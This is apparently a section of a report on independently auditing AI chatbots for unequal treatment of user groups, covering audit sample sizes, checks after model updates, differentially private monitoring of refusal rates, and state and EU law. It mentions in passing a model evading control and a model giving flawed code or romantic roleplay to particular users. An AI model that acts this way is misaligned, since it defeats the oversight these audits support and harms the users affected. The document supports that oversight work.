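The new plan needs five identities, one for each age value. At 1,000 responses each, the auditor collects 5,000 responses instead of another 23,000. If the age classifier is retrained, the auditor can keep the results on how the teenage and adult versions behave, provided those versions have not changed.

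Model updates are the hardest to keep up with. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's list of its system cards, has two entries for October 2026 updates to GPT‑6 Luna. If about half of Juniper's 23 identities use the app, the audit needs roughly 12,000 responses, which take ten days to collect at the query rate that Wang, Baumann and colleagues set for themselves.

A practical compromise is to run a short check on the day of each update and repeat the full array a few times a year. The short check covers every declared condition and every fault found earlier. Auditors should then write in the coverage statement that the latest version has passed only the short check, which isn't designed to find new conditions.

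The auditor also needs to know when the system changes. The contract can require the developer to announce changes, and the auditor can send a small fixed set of prompts every day as a backup. A sudden shift in the answers would be a reason to ask what changed.

### Monitoring real users without exposing them

Between audits, the developer can compare how the system treats real groups of users, for example by tracking how often it refuses each group's requests. A difference in refusal rates is weak evidence that the system treats teenagers and adults differently, because they ask about different things. For a fair comparison, the developer can take a random sample of real requests, remove personal details and send each one again under two test identities. The topics then reflect real use, and the two requests in each pair differ only in the user's identity.

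A request may reveal who wrote it even without a name, so the developer should use only requests from people who have agreed to this use. It should run the comparison on its own machines, with code the auditor has checked, so that only the scores need to leave the company.

Totals for small groups can expose people too. If a report shows that the system refused all three users at one company, anyone who knows who those users are learns that each was refused. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each total. If each person can change a count by at most one, a standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8 when ε is 0.5.

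If 1,900 users in a group of 10,000 got a refusal, the noise changes the 19% refusal rate by only about 0.03 percentage points. If four users in a group of 20 got one, it changes the 20% rate by about 14 points. The method therefore works well for large groups such as teenagers or free-plan users, but it would hide harm aimed at one company's staff. Test identities are better for small groups like that.

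Small groups also take longer to monitor. A group that sends 50 requests a day would need three weeks to produce the 1,055 responses required by the earlier power calculation.

Checking whether a system treats users differently by identity requires identity data. A developer that began recording every user's religion to look for religious bias would create a new danger for the people it meant to protect. A reasonable approach is to monitor live traffic only by attributes the product already records to apply its rules, such as age group, plan and security approval. To test for bias by religion, ethnicity or politics, auditors can use invented users, or volunteers who choose what to share. This protects privacy, but auditors could miss a bias that appears only in the long histories of real accounts.

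The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must protect the sensitive data and eventually delete it.

### What the law requires

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first US law to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that it applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computation.

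The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that fails to get an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

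These audits concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from help with weapons of mass destruction, from cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading control. This definition would exclude romantic roleplay with a teenager and most cases of a model giving flawed code to one company's staff.

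The audit could still cover a user tier indirectly. The act requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If a developer promised in its framework that only vetted scientists could get advanced help with dangerous biology, the auditor would presumably have to check whether the system enforced that limit. As Levi and colleagues describe it, the act contains no general duty to compare treatment across kinds of users.

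According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence voluntarily committed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Some laws require comparisons between groups. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless the tools have had an independent bias audit within the past year. The audit compares outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the city's rules also require results for combinations of the two. The law protects job candidates rather than chatbot users, but the combined results are a small example of testing pairs of attributes.
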